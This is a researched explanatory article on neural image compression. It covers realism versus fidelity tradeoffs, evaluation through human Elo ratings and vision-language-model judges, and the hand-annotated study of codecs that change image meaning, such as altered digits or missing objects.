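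The encoder and decoder can bring the bit rate back down to that in the third column if they share enough random numbers. In the method Yang and Mandt describe, both sides run the same pseudo-random number generator from the same seed to produce the same long list of candidates. The encoder chooses a candidate based on the source and sends only its position in the list, and the decoder looks it up. The result varies with the random list but still depends on the source. However, the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the information sent, so practical codecs send it in small chunks and use a few extra bits for each.

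A realism constraint can also change what the encoder keeps. Chen and Khisti report that for a Gaussian source with many components, a codec that minimises squared error gives no bits to the weakest components, which in pictures are often fine detail. Once the codec must also meet a binding realism constraint, the best allocation gives every component some bits. The constraint can therefore lead the encoder to send real information about texture, as well as leading the decoder to invent it.

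### A decoder that ignores its source

The usual objection to realism as a goal is that a decoder can produce perfectly realistic images even when it receives nothing, as in the zero-bit row of the table. Hamdi and Gündüz give the example of drawing a good picture at random from a fixed database.

The 3 dB ceiling doesn't protect against this. With zero bits, the lowest-error reconstruction is the average of all images, a featureless blur, and an unrelated photograph is only 3 dB worse. The ceiling only limits how much error realism adds relative to the best blur, and in very small files even the best blur may show very little. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, Blau and Michaeli found that at two bits per digit, enough to distinguish only four of the ten digits, most of the realistic reconstructions showed the wrong digit.

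Defenders reply that realism was always meant to be read alongside rate and distortion, and the function $R(D,P)$ contains all three. In their first paper, Blau and Michaeli recommended that researchers always report both a full-reference and a no-reference score, and they named medical imaging as a field where accuracy may matter more. Defenders would prefer the more realistic of two codecs with equal file sizes and equal distortion, and that preference is hard to dispute.

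This reply covers the unrelated photograph, which would have a very low PSNR, but not the false digit. A codec could turn 8s into 6s exactly as often as it turns 6s into 8s, in a collection where the two are equally common and appear in similar settings. The distribution of its pictures would stay the same, so its realism would not change. One small digit also barely lowers the PSNR of a large photograph, so all three numbers can be excellent even when the digit is wrong.

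### Realism given what was sent

A tighter definition closes part of this gap. Chen and Khisti describe a version that compares the two distributions separately for each compressed file $J$:

$$\tfrac{1}{n}\,\phi\left(p_{X^n|J},\, p_{\hat{X}^n|J}\right) \le P$$

Here $\phi$ is the divergence and $n$ is the number of samples in the sequence. When $P$ is zero, the reconstructions of a file must have exactly the same distribution as the sources that produce that file. If the file determines that the digit is an 8, the decoder must draw an 8, so the codec that swaps digits doesn't meet this condition. HiFiC approximates the condition in practice by giving its discriminator the latent along with the picture.

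With squared error, Wasserstein-2 distance and no shared randomness, the tighter rule doesn't worsen the tradeoff between rate and distortion compared with requiring realism of the whole sequence, since posterior sampling satisfies both. But it only prevents the decoder from producing images inconsistent with the file. If an 8 and a 6 are equally likely given the file, the decoder must still produce the wrong digit half the time. At zero bits, the rule is no stricter than the original definition.

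Liang, Niu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* that the theory postulates the divergence term, which does not follow from the classical goal of recovering the source. They derive a term of this kind by changing the goal, so that the decoder may return any picture that counts as equivalent to the source.

A codec might reasonably reconstruct gravel as any arrangement of similar stones, but it should reconstruct a serial number with the same digits. Statistical likeness is therefore a good goal where viewers would accept one plausible reconstruction in place of another, and a poor one elsewhere. A divergence between distributions of images does not identify which case applies.

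### Can a single picture be realistic?

A divergence needs many pictures, but people readily call a single picture unrealistic. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, explains why the obvious single-picture scores fail. One such score is the picture's probability under a good model of real images, but the most probable outcome can be unrealistic. If a coin is very slightly biased towards heads, its most probable long sequence is all heads, which anyone would take as a sign that something was broken. Similarly, models of natural images tend to give high probability to flat, empty pictures.

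Another candidate is typicality, which means that a sample's probability is about as high as is usual for real samples. This fails for a fair coin because every sequence of flips of a given length has the same probability, so every sequence is typical.

Theis proposes to compare two explanations of the picture:

$$U(x) = -\log P(x) - K(x)$$

$K(x)$ is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs $x$. For 1,000 heads in a row from a fair coin, the first term is 1,000 bits, but a program that prints "heads" 1,000 times is very short, so $U$ is large. Some process simpler than coin-tossing probably produced the sequence. A genuinely random sequence has no such short program, so its $U$ is near zero or below.

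No computer can calculate $K$ in general, so $U$ can't be used directly as a score and has to be approximated. Theis cites one encouraging approximation, in which researchers replaced $K$ with the size of the image's losslessly compressed file and got much better at detecting images that did not belong to a collection.

The same work likens a divergence to an observer who has seen unlimited examples of a codec's output, and a no-reference metric to one with no memory of earlier pictures. Human viewers fall in between, so Theis also defines a version of $U$ that scores small batches. Assuming a more limited observer has a practical benefit. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025), a codec can reach the theoretical limit without shared randomness if critics judge single reconstructions, even when the critics include every test a computer could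 run.

None of these critics compares the output with the source image. Theis explicitly counts a picture that a model has memorised from its training data as realistic, because it is a real photograph. A decoder that returned a memorised photograph of a different street would therefore pass as realistic. Theis's formula for compression relies on a separate distortion term to prevent this.

### Wasserstein distortion

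Some researchers have tried to replace separate realism and fidelity scores with one. *Wasserstein Distortion* (Qiu, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) starts from human vision. People see exact detail at the centre of their gaze. Towards the edge of vision, according to the model it builds on, the brain keeps only summary statistics over larger and larger regions.

Their measure first computes features at every location in both pictures. Around each location $n$ it collects nearby features into a distribution, giving closer ones more weight. It then measures the Wasserstein distance $W_p$ between the source's distribution $y_{n,\sigma}$ and the reconstruction's distribution $\hat{y}_{n,\sigma}$, raises it to the power $p$, and averages the results over all $N$ locations:

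$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[W_p\left(y_{n,\sigma},\, \hat{y}_{n,\sigma}\right)\right]^p$$

The pooling width $\sigma$ sets how close points must be to count as "nearby". When $\sigma$ is zero, the measure compares the images point by point, and it equals mean squared error if the features are pixel values and $p = 2$. The distortion between two separate samples of the same texture is almost zero when $\sigma$ is large. *Low-Rate, Low-Distortion Compression with Wasserstein Distortion* (2024) shows that, for textures, the measure in the limit of large $\sigma$ equals the distance between the distributions of images and reconstructions, which is realism in Blau and Michaeli's sense.

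If every feature in a window of three counts equally, the repeating patterns *abcabc* and *bcabca* have zero distortion between them, although they differ at every position. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by using weights that fade with distance. They tested the measure by starting from random pixels and adjusting them for up to 4,000 steps to bring them close to a reference picture. By varying $\sigma$ across the picture, they produced textures that matched the reference at one spot and gradually became an independent version of it further away.

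Wasserstein distortion could then penalize redrawn gravel lightly and a changed digit heavily, which neither PSNR nor FID does. Hamdi and Gündüz report that it has contributed to a state-of-the-art codec. But someone, or some program, must choose the pooling width $\sigma$ for each part of the picture, and so decide which details matter. If $\sigma$ is wide over a serial number, the measure would treat the digits as a texture and might hardly penalize a change in their order.

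### The trade-off in working codecs

Codec researchers usually measure the trade-off between realism and pixel fidelity by plotting FID against PSNR at a fixed bitrate. An ordinary codec gives one point on this plot. *Multi-Realism Image Compression with a Conditional Generator* (Agustsson, Minnen and colleagues, 2022) presents a decoder that can produce a whole curve of points from one file. The paper responds to a common criticism of generative codecs, that users cannot tell which details the decoder added.

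Their decoder takes a second input, the realism weight $\beta$, which the person opening the file can set. During training, $\beta$ varies at random and multiplies the parts of the loss that reward natural appearance:

$$\lambda' R + \tfrac{1}{100}\,\text{MSE} + \beta\left(-\log D_{\text{adv}}(\hat{y},\hat{x}_\beta) + C_P\,\text{LPIPS}\right)$$

With the weights $\lambda'$ and $C_P$ fixed, the network learns to produce a smooth, accurate picture when $\beta$ is 0 and a sharp, detailed one when $\beta$ is high. FID was best at $\beta = 2.56$, so the researchers made that the top setting. For one picture stored in 2,345 bytes, raising $\beta$ from the lowest setting to the highest made the result much sharper and lowered PSNR by 1.1 dB.

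They compared codecs at 0.14 bits per pixel on CLIC2020 and at 0.26 on 30,000 small images from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. At the top setting, the decoder matched or beat HiFiC's FID with a PSNR about 1 dB higher, so HiFiC's level of realism was possible with less distortion. At the bottom setting, the decoder's FID was about 40% lower than that of codecs without a generative decoder.

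Agustsson and colleagues were somewhat surprised that high realism lowered PSNR by no more than about 1 to 1.5 dB. That is 26% to 41% more squared error, well below the theoretical ceiling of 100%. The comparison is loose because a low FID does not guarantee perfect realism, and because the decoder's most accurate setting was still about 0.5 dB short of the best codec on the Kodak images.

A viewer can compare the pictures decoded at different settings, since a texture that appears only at high $\beta$ is probably the decoder's invention. This check can fail when the smooth picture is itself wrong, as with the rare cross that averages away into the sky. Decoding the file again does not help either, because each file and setting gives only one picture, with no sign that others would have fitted the file equally well. In theory, the decoder should be random at low rates, but the researchers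 left random noise out after finding that it made no difference in a version with a fixed $\beta$ at the rates they studied.

*Towards Image Compression with Perfect Realism at Ultra-Low Bitrates*, a 2023 paper by Careil, Muckley and colleagues, introduced PerCo, a diffusion codec designed for realism in much smaller files. The encoder sends a short caption and a coarse quantised description, and a diffusion model generates an image to fit them. At its lowest rate of about 0.003 bits per pixel, a Kodak photograph takes up roughly 150 bytes. "Perfect realism" describes how natural the images look as a set, though a reader could easily take it as a promise about each one. It is a coherent goal even at this rate, since it is possible at zero bits.

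*Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (Wang, Bi and Zhang, 2026) makes the trade-off adjustable without new training by using an existing image generator such as Stable Diffusion. The encoder uses shared randomness to send a noisy version of the picture, and the noise level determines the file size. The decoder then removes the noise, and a parameter $\rho$ controls how far it goes towards realism. At $\rho = 1$, the result is perfectly realistic in theory if the generator has learned the distribution of real images exactly. For a Gaussian source, $\rho = 0$ gives the minimum squared error.

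Wang and colleagues proved that their method approaches the theoretical limit for a single Gaussian variable. They rely on experiments with the Kodak and DIV2K images for photographs. Their method needs one model for every combination of file size and realism together, whereas HiFiC would need 50 separately trained models to cover ten file sizes and five levels of realism. Coding and decoding a Kodak image takes 2.3 to 9.5 seconds, compared with 2.2 for HiFiC.

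They found that in small files, a high $\rho$ gave vivid, sharp pictures whose details could be unfaithful to the source. Lowering it suppressed the invented detail and left a smoother picture. In larger files, the pictures were sharp and faithful at every setting, as the theory predicts. However, $\rho$ applies to the whole picture, so lowering it to avoid a false digit also smooths the grass, where invented detail would do no harm.

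## The case for human preference

Supporters of human preference start from the observation that a person comparing a reconstruction with its source can judge a serial number more strictly than the lawn behind it, without a formula for weighing the two. They argue that most photographs exist for people to look at, so a codec is good to the extent that viewers find its pictures close to the originals. On this view, PSNR, LPIPS and FID are only easily computed predictions of what viewers would say, and researchers should ask viewers when those predictions conflict.

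The case for human preference relies on tests with thousands of votes, in which raters can see the source image but do not know which codec produced each picture. Having many votes averages out individual taste, and hiding the codecs' names keeps their reputations from influencing the raters.

Showing raters the source image matters most when the concern is fabrication. *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) presents a codec and uses a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text, to score its reconstructions. As the files shrank towards 0.001 bits per pixel, the scores for how recognisable and well formed the pictures were hardly changed, but the score for how well their content matched the source fell from 61.5 to 17.2. Raters who saw only the reconstructions could not detect that loss.

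Participants in *Region-Adaptive Generative Compression with Spatially Varying Diffusion Models* (2026) chose the reconstruction they preferred, so they could have favored a prettier picture over a more accurate one. The image-hosting company Cloudinary notes that when raters don't know which picture is the source, a compressed copy can outscore it, typically because compression has smoothed away noise or grain.

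### How votes become Elo scores

Many studies follow the method of the Challenge on Learned Image Compression (CLIC), a contest that researchers from ETH Zurich, Twitter and Google started in 2018. *Learned Image Compression and Perceptual Metric Challenge* (Versari, Cutler and Johnston, 2022) describes the 2022 rules. Entrants had to reach average file sizes of 0.075, 0.15 and 0.3 bits per pixel. They could not change their decoders after the organisers released the test photographs, so nobody could tune a codec to the photographs.

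A rater gets a random crop of 768 by 768 pixels and can ask for another until one shows something worth comparing. The organisers preferred crops because a whole photograph may have several kinds of damage, which the rater would have to weigh against each other. The rater then switches back and forth between two versions of the crop at least three times and picks one. In one question out of ten, one version is the untouched source, and the organisers discard any session in which the rater gets fewer than 80% of these right. According to *This year* (Jona, 2025), the contest added an optional early round of human rating in 2025.

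Each vote counts as a game between two players. If codecs A and B have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the Elo model predicts that A wins with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

After the vote, A's score changes by a constant times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and this prediction. B's score changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The HiFiC study used a constant of 30.

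Suppose both codecs start at 1,500 and A wins the first vote. The formula gave each a 50% chance, so A gains 15 points and B loses 15. A now has a 54.3% chance of winning the next vote. If B wins it, B gains 30 × 0.543 = 16.3 points and leads by 1,501.3 to 1,498.7, although each codec has won once. To remove this effect of order, Mentzer and colleagues shuffled the votes 10,000 times and took each codec's median score. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 200 to winning 76%.

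Raters also differ in how carefully they look. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, allow for this by giving every rater a quality $q$ between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{rater picks } A) = q\,\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B} + (1-q)\,\frac{1}{2}$$

The fraction is the Bradley-Terry model, which is equivalent to the Elo formula with $\lambda = 10^{R/400}$. The rest of the time, the rater in effect tosses a coin.

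They tried three ways of computing scores on about 4,000 votes from a CLIC test set, with the source itself among the contestants. Fifty raters had passed tests of colour vision and of sensitivity to faint shapes, and 62 had taken no such tests. Using only the votes of the unscreened group, two of the three methods failed to rank the source first, and one of those two was the method CLIC has used. The two groups cast almost equal numbers of votes, so the number of votes does not explain the failure. (Theis works for Mabyduck, the company whose platform collected these votes.)

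### The HiFiC study

Mentzer and colleagues modelled their 2020 study of HiFiC on CLIC. They took 20 random photographs from CLIC2020 and compared nine versions of each: HiFiC at three file sizes, the same network without its GAN, a codec trained on squared error at three file sizes, and BPG at two. Participants each made an average of 348 choices in about an hour, or about one every ten seconds.

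At 0.120 bits per pixel, HiFiC scored about as well as BPG at 0.390 and the squared-error codec at 0.405, which both used more than three times as many bits. At 0.237, HiFiC scored better than BPG at 0.504. The version without a GAN used almost as many bits as HiFiC at its lowest bitrate and had the same distortion terms in its loss, but it ranked eighth out of nine.

None of the six metrics in the study reproduced the raters' full order. FID and KID penalised the codecs trained on squared error too heavily, and LPIPS favoured codecs trained on LPIPS. For the four codecs that shared HiFiC's network and distortion terms, however, FID, KID and NIQE all gave the same order as the raters. Mentzer and colleagues concluded that these scores can guide development but that no metric could yet fully replace a user study.

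One of the 20 photographs contained a lot of small text, which HiFiC made look as if it were typeset in another script. On that picture, BPG took the first two places and the three versions of HiFiC came fourth, sixth and eighth. On each of the other 19, a version of HiFiC came first or second. The raters clearly penalised the ruined text, but one picture in 20 has little effect on an overall Elo score.

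### PICO

Tatwawadi, Rahimzadeh and colleagues at Apple ran a much larger test for a codec fast enough to use on a phone, described in *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (2026). They collected 74,925 blind comparisons from 610 reviewers through Mabyduck, which screened them. Reviewers compared versions of photographs from CLIC2020, Kodak and DIV2K, with the source as a reference. The display magnified the pictures twofold unless the reviewer changed the setting.

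At equal ratings, Apple's codec, PICO, needed between a third and 43% of the bits of five standard or forthcoming formats: JPEG AI, VVC, VVC's experimental successor ECM, and the open video formats AV1 and AV2. It also needed 20% to 40% fewer bits than its three closest rivals: HiFiC; the multi-realism codec of Agustsson, Minnen and colleagues; and C3-WD, a codec trained on Wasserstein distortion. According to *Good, Cheap, and Fast* (2025), which introduced C3-WD, the codec has similar visual quality to HiFiC at a given file size, and its decoder does less than 1% as much arithmetic as HiFiC's.

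The codecs that PICO's reviewers preferred had poor PSNR. The codecs with the best PSNR, including VVC and ECM, needed two to three times as many bits to get the same ratings. One objection to the 2018 study by Agustsson, Tschannen and colleagues is that participants chose the picture they liked better, which may not be the one closer to the original. PICO partly answers this objection, because its reviewers judged against a reference and still favoured codecs with more pixel error. If pixel error captured what people mean by "close to the original", the reviewers' ranking and the PSNR ranking should have been much more alike.

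Even so, Tatwawadi and colleagues did not drop pixel error from PICO's training. The distortion part of the loss is

$$D = \text{MSE} + w_1\,\text{LPIPS} + w_2\,\text{MS-SSIM} + w_3\,\text{Tiling} + w_4\,\text{Text} + w_5\,\text{GAN}$$

where each $w$ is a weight. (The tiling term prevents colour mismatches between the square tiles that PICO processes separately.) They found that the GAN term greatly improved realism but produced artefacts and invented details unless the loss also contained suitable pixel and perceptual terms. Combining several such terms worked better than relying on one, because the GAN could otherwise exploit the weaknesses of that one. They trained the codec on squared error alone before introducing the GAN.

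Text needed separate treatment during training. An existing text detector marks the regions that contain writing. In those regions, a text term in the loss heavily penalizes absolute pixel error, and the GAN term has less weight. Without the text term, small writing was illegible in the paper's example at 0.20 bits per pixel. On about 100 pictures with small text, the term cut the average absolute error in text regions from 0.0093 to 0.0046.

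That measures pixel error, however, not the number of wrong characters. Minimising absolute error also doesn't produce the blur that, under squared error, warns the reader that a digit is uncertain. The earlier pixel had an 80% chance of being 50 and a 20% chance of being 200. Expected squared error is lowest at 80, a compromise between the two, but expected absolute error is lowest at 50, so a decoder that minimised only absolute error would draw the 8 with no sign of doubt. The text term can still make digits more accurate, because it also trains the encoder and can lead it to send more information about them. But the digits that remain wrong may look as crisp as the correct ones.

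### A language model as the judge

Thousands of votes may be enough to compare finished codecs, but training needs far more judgements than people can supply. *VLIC* (Sargent, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses judgements from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model. The codec's diffusion decoder can produce two different pictures from one file. Gemini receives the source and both reconstructions, describes the differences and gives a rating from −5 to 5, with positive numbers favouring the second reconstruction. Training then makes the decoder more likely to produce the preferred picture and less likely to produce the other.

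The ratings are unreliable when the pictures are very similar. In one case Gemini preferred whichever picture came second, first because of an animal's whiskers and then, with the order reversed, because of the texture of a flower. Sargent and colleagues therefore ask about every pair in both orders. If $v(A,B)$ is the rating when A comes first, the verdict is

$$\text{sign}\left[v(A,B) - v(B,A)\right]$$

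where a positive result means that B wins. A model that gives +2 to the second picture both times produces a result of zero, so its bias towards second place cancels out. They repeat this with three random seeds, add up the verdicts, and discard the pair unless LPIPS picks the same winner.

Their human raters generally preferred VLIC to HiFiC and PerCo, though it did worse than an older GAN codec, PO-ELIC, on the 30 photographs of CLIC 2022. Gemini contributed only a little to VLIC's performance. Adding its verdicts to those from LPIPS raised the Elo score by 20 points at the smaller file size and by 9 at the larger one, compared with training on LPIPS verdicts alone. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 53% and 51% of the votes against the LPIPS-only version.

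Sargent and colleagues checked whether Gemini's choices resemble people's by comparing them with two sets of human judgements. The first covers the distorted patches that Zhang, Isola and colleagues gathered for LPIPS. The second contains 5,401 comparisons of compressed pictures, each rated by at least three people.

| Judge | Agreement on distorted patches | Agreement on compressed pictures |
|---|---|---|
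| One person | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| LPIPS | 69.6% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.4% | 83.8% |

For the compressed pictures, the figure for one person comes from comparing a single vote with the average of the remaining votes. A formula matches human opinion better than one person does. Sargent and colleagues explain that the compressed pictures were very close to their sources, which made individual votes noisy.

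A simple model shows how a metric can agree with the majority of raters more often than another rater does. Suppose that for every pair there is one picture that most people would choose, and that each rater picks it 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three raters then picks it 89.6% of the time. A fourth rater agrees with that majority only 73.8% of the time, because both the rater and the majority sometimes make mistakes. A metric that always picks the popular picture agrees with the majority 89.6% of the time. It beats the fourth rater because it makes no mistakes from inattention, even if it detects nothing that people cannot see.

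High agreement of this kind also carries over any blind spot that the raters share. If all of them overlook a changed digit, a metric can match them perfectly and overlook it too. (Training a codec on a learned metric raises a further problem, since the codec may learn to exploit the metric's errors.)

Sargent and colleagues argue from the perception-distortion trade-off that researchers have to decide which scores count most, and that Elo should outrank PSNR. They call Elo the gold standard because it is calculated directly from thousands of human ratings of the test pictures, and they rank PSNR last because it predicts those ratings poorly. The trade-off does make a choice necessary, but choosing Elo follows only if the picture's purpose is to look right to a viewer. That is reasonable to assume for a holiday photograph but doubtful for a scanned invoice or a photograph of a number plate.

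They also tried a more factual reward. Gemini read the text in the source and in each reconstruction, and the reward depended on the edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one reading into the other. The codec learned to erase all the text. If a sign has ten letters, a blank sign is at most ten edits away, while a garbled one can be further off. Other versions of the reward helped slightly on average, but the improvement was rarely noticeable.

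### Invented grass and invented text

People accept some invented detail. In *Conditional Hallucinations for Image Compression*, Aczel and Wattenhofer (2024) collected 5,408 choices from volunteers, who selected which of two reconstructions looked closer to the original image. One came from a codec trained on squared error, which tends to blur, and the other from HiFiC, which tends to invent detail. The researchers then trained a network to predict the choice from the original image alone.

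The network predicted that people would prefer HiFiC for textures such as grass, skin and cloth, and the blurrier codec for text, small faces and straight lines. Critics of fabrication would want the same division.

Aczel and Wattenhofer used the predictions to train a new codec, ConHa, with the loss

$$\lambda R + \text{MSE} + \beta w\left(\text{LPIPS} - \log D_{\text{adv}}\right)$$

Here $w$ is the predicted preference for invention. When $w$ is near zero, training mainly minimises squared error, and when it is near one, training is much like HiFiC's. The decoder does not need $w$ to decode a picture, because it learns during training which kinds of content people prefer to have invented. It can therefore invent gravel but not the lettering on a shirt in the same photograph.

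In a second study, 40 people made 1,531 choices, with a median time of 7.8 seconds each. ConHa beat HiFiC at all three file sizes. At the smallest size, the only one with the full comparison, it also beat the squared-error codec and a version of itself that used one average weight for every picture. That last version did little better than HiFiC, so the gain came from varying the weight with the content. Compared with HiFiC, ConHa had slightly better PSNR, slightly worse FID, and similar MS-SSIM and LPIPS. Supporters of human preference can cite this result because the votes reflected an improvement in where the codec invents detail, and the usual metrics did not.

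The predicted preferences behind it were mild, however. For most pictures, the predicted chance that a person would favour HiFiC was between 50% and 60%. Either people had no strong preference for most pictures, or the network could not predict it. Aczel and Wattenhofer amplified these predictions before training, so that a prediction of 51% became a weight of about 0.98. The division between grass and text is clearest at the extremes.

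### What a vote records

The raters' dislike of invented text may also have a less reassuring cause. HiFiC's small text often looks wrong, like writing in an unknown alphabet, and a rater can reject it as ugly without reading a single word. The 6 on the camera lens looks perfectly normal. Votes against garbled letters are therefore weak evidence that raters would reject a clean but false digit. (A laboratory study has tested separately whether viewers notice changed content.)

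Raters may never see the digit. A crop of 768 by 768 pixels covers about a fifth of the lens photograph, and a rater looking for an interesting region could easily choose another part. Sargent and colleagues showed their raters random crops of the large CLIC photographs, and resized the pictures to 480 pixels wide to fit different screens. Small print can become unreadable at that size whether or not the codec has changed it.

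Even when the altered detail is on screen, the rater has only seconds to find it. Cloudinary compares judging two very similar pictures side by side to a spot-the-difference puzzle, and recommends showing them in turn in the same place, as CLIC does. JPEG has a method for assessing small differences, AIC-3, which *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* applies to JPEG AI. These methods help raters see that something has changed, but raters are still usually asked which picture looks closer overall. A rater who notices the false digit may reasonably decide that it matters less than a much sharper face.

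Averaging over pictures then hides the cases where raters did object. Suppose one picture in 20 contains writing, and codec A alters the writing every time. If A loses to codec B on those pictures and wins on all the others, it gets 95% of the votes, which corresponds to a lead of about 510 Elo points. A separate Elo score for pictures with text would reveal the problem, as the ranking for the text-heavy photograph did in the HiFiC study.

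Supporters can also change the question they ask raters. Sargent and colleagues asked people which image was more similar to the original, but told Gemini to treat a distortion that changes a picture's meaning as more serious than one that changes its texture. Giving people the same instruction would probably make them stricter about digits and faces, but it would still produce only a ranking. If one codec turns an 8 into a crisp 6 and the other turns it into an unreadable smudge, the rater has to choose one, and the vote does not record that neither picture shows an 8.

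## The case for checking meaning directly

Checking whether an 8 is still an 8 after compression requires comparing what the source and the reconstruction depict. Hofer and Böhme argue for making this comparison directly, because neither pixel error nor realism scores measure whether the two depict the same thing.

A car with its brake lights off, for example, is as realistic as one with them on. Neural reconstructions also tend to look clean, which can create "a false sense of trust" (Hofer and Böhme, 2025, *Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression*).

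This affects which flaws researchers should tackle first. *JPEG AI Image Compression Visual Artifacts* (2024) presents detection methods and 46,440 images for studying visible damage to text, colour, texture and borders. It focuses on damage that is worse than a conventional codec would cause. Hofer and Böhme would start with changes of meaning instead. A codec with fewer visible flaws but just as many false details could mislead people more.

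An important detail can also be tiny, and the photographer may not know that it matters. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, police used a bystander's phone photograph to identify a suspect in the crowd. The relevant part covered 0.2% of the pixels. A codec like PICO, which finds and protects text, would not have given that part extra protection.

### What counts as a miscompression

Hofer and Böhme's test for a miscompression is whether a person would describe part of the picture differently. Their definition covers only neural codecs, although the Xerox copiers also changed digits. In a doctoral dissertation, *The Role of Lossy Compression in Digital Image Forensics*, Hofer (2026) separates the two by cause. The copiers had an isolated programming error that Xerox could correct, while neural codecs make systematic errors because they fill in pictures from what they learned in training.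 The distinction is less clean than that, because Ye and Cosman had warned that substitutions were inevitable in the kind of compression the copiers used, even without a bug.

For their 2024 taxonomy, Hofer and Böhme inspected reconstructions of 552 pictures by hand. They found miscompressions in all five codecs they tried and sorted these errors by what had happened to the image signal.

| Category | What changes | Example |
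|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Brightness, colour saturation or the strength of fine detail | A watch showing the time appears to be switched off (HiFiC, 0.19 bpp) |
| Geometry | Position, angle, size or slant | A leaf in the foreground looks like a crack in the floor (HiFiC, 0.17 bpp) |
| Shape | Outline | Arrow-shaped traffic lights become round (CDC, 0.22 bpp) |

Many real cases combine several of these effects. A separate flag, SYMBOL, marks high-impact changes to things with a specific cultural meaning, such as letters, numerals, road signs, gestures or wedding rings. It would apply to the traffic lights, since a round green light typically lets drivers go in any direction, and to the 8 that became a 6 in the lens photograph. It would not apply to the leaf, a change Hofer and Böhme consider probably harmless.

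The categories describe the signal and do not separate fabrication from omission. A cross that vanishes from a church tower counts as a change of amplitude, because its contrast with the sky has dropped to zero. An added object is harder to classify. Hofer and Böhme had mostly seen amplitude fall, but could not rule out that it sometimes rises. In their later dataset, JPEG AI added an antenna to a roof.

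Sorting errors this way lets users decide which ones they can tolerate. A traffic camera, for example, has to preserve number plates. Hofer and Böhme suggest that a codec could deliberately change faces to protect privacy.

### The annotators' decision tree

To count miscompressions in thousands of pictures, Hofer and Böhme needed annotators to apply the definition consistently. They gave them a decision tree with four questions:

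1. Has an object appeared, disappeared or changed? If not, the annotator moves on.
2. Is the object identifiable, and does it carry meaning? If not, the annotator moves on.
3. Does the reconstruction itself contain any hint of the change? If not, the annotator labels a miscompression immediately.
4. If there is a hint, would a viewer expect such a change from the visible quality of the surrounding area? The annotator labels a miscompression only if the answer is no.

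In one picture, a museum visitor's purple bag turned blue. The change was visible, and the bag's colour could help to identify it. The reconstruction showed no sign that the bag had been purple, so the annotator could label the change at the third question.

The fourth question was needed to judge a street scene used for training. A lantern had disappeared from the front of a house, but its mount was still on the wall, a hint that something was missing. Because the area around it was well reconstructed, a viewer would not expect a lantern to have disappeared, so the loss counted as a miscompression. A birthmark missing from a portrait also counted, but faint freckles missing from another face did not, since a viewer could guess that such marks might have been lost.

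The last two questions restrict the count to changes that are likely to deceive. If a codec visibly ruins a serial number along with everything around it, the annotator labels nothing, even though the number is gone. A low count can therefore mean that a codec preserves meaning well, or that its failures are obvious. Hofer and Böhme noticed in 2024 that CDC, the diffusion codec, was more likely than HiFiC to destroy text visibly, which made misreading less likely.

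### The SCLIC dataset

For the resulting dataset, SCLIC, Hofer and Böhme started with 2,491 pictures from CLIC, DIV2K and RAISE and kept 1,563 that showed people, writing, signs, vehicles, buildings, other human-made structures, or clear shadows and reflections. They compressed each one with four of six codecs at two settings, aiming for about 0.25 and 0.75 bits per pixel, which gave 12,504 reconstructions. Three trained student assistants had examined 10,828 of them by publication.

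The assistants could switch between the source and the reconstruction, zoom in, and display a map of the pixel differences. They drew a tight box around each miscompression. They could not tell from the file names which codec had produced each picture. Each assistant worked an average of seven hours a week for ten months, which came to roughly five minutes per reconstruction, whereas raters in the HiFiC study spent about ten seconds on each choice.

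They made 18,019 annotations, 15,207 of them at the low setting. The table gives the codecs' actual average bitrates and the share of viewed reconstructions with at least one miscompression.

| Codec | Trained for | Bpp, low / high | Affected, low | Affected, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | Squared error | 0.27 / 1.08 | 47.4% | 3.2% |
| Hyperprior | MS-SSIM | 0.25 / 0.74 | 53.6% | 15.2% |
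| HiFiC | Squared error, LPIPS and a GAN | 0.15 / 0.44 | 69.2% | 23.9% |
| STF | Squared error | 0.26 / 0.52 | 62.8% | 25.7% |
| CDC | Diffusion with LPIPS | 0.25 / 0.63 | 49.4% | 20.1% |
| JPEG AI | Squared error and MS-SSIM | 0.26 / 0.76 | 64.5% | 16.5% |

The hyperprior codec is an early design that many later ones build on, and STF adds transformer networks, which can relate distant parts of a picture to each other. Hofer and Böhme summarise the results as about one picture in two at the low setting and one in five at the high setting. Weighting each codec by the number of reconstructions viewed gives 60% and 18%.

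An affected picture had between 3.5 and 5.4 annotations on average at the low setting, depending on the codec, and between 1.6 and 3.9 at the high one. These figures understate the number of changed objects because, when the same error affected several similar objects, the assistants annotated only the first three and marked the picture as having repeated errors. In one JPEG AI reconstruction, for example, every red flag disappeared. Repeated errors occurred in 5% to 52% of affected pictures, depending on the codec and setting.

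The errors were small. According to Hofer, a typical miscompression covers on the order of 0.1% of the pixels.

### Why the table is not a ranking

HiFiC had the highest rate at the low setting, but also the smallest files, at 0.15 bits per pixel compared with 0.25 to 0.27 for the others. The hyperprior codec trained on squared error had by far the lowest rate at the high setting, where it used more bits per pixel (1.08) than any other codec. Hofer and Böhme found that differences in bitrate explained much of the variation in the annotated area, and they warn against treating the figures as a benchmark.

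The dissertation attributes the difference between 3.2% and 15.2% for the two hyperprior codecs at the high setting to training on a perceptual metric. But the version trained on squared error used 46% more bits, and the assistants saw the two versions on different pictures, because Hofer and Böhme had split the collection into halves and used only HiFiC and JPEG AI on both. The dataset paper more cautiously leaves open whether the 3.2% rate came from the larger files or from a decoder with no generative part.

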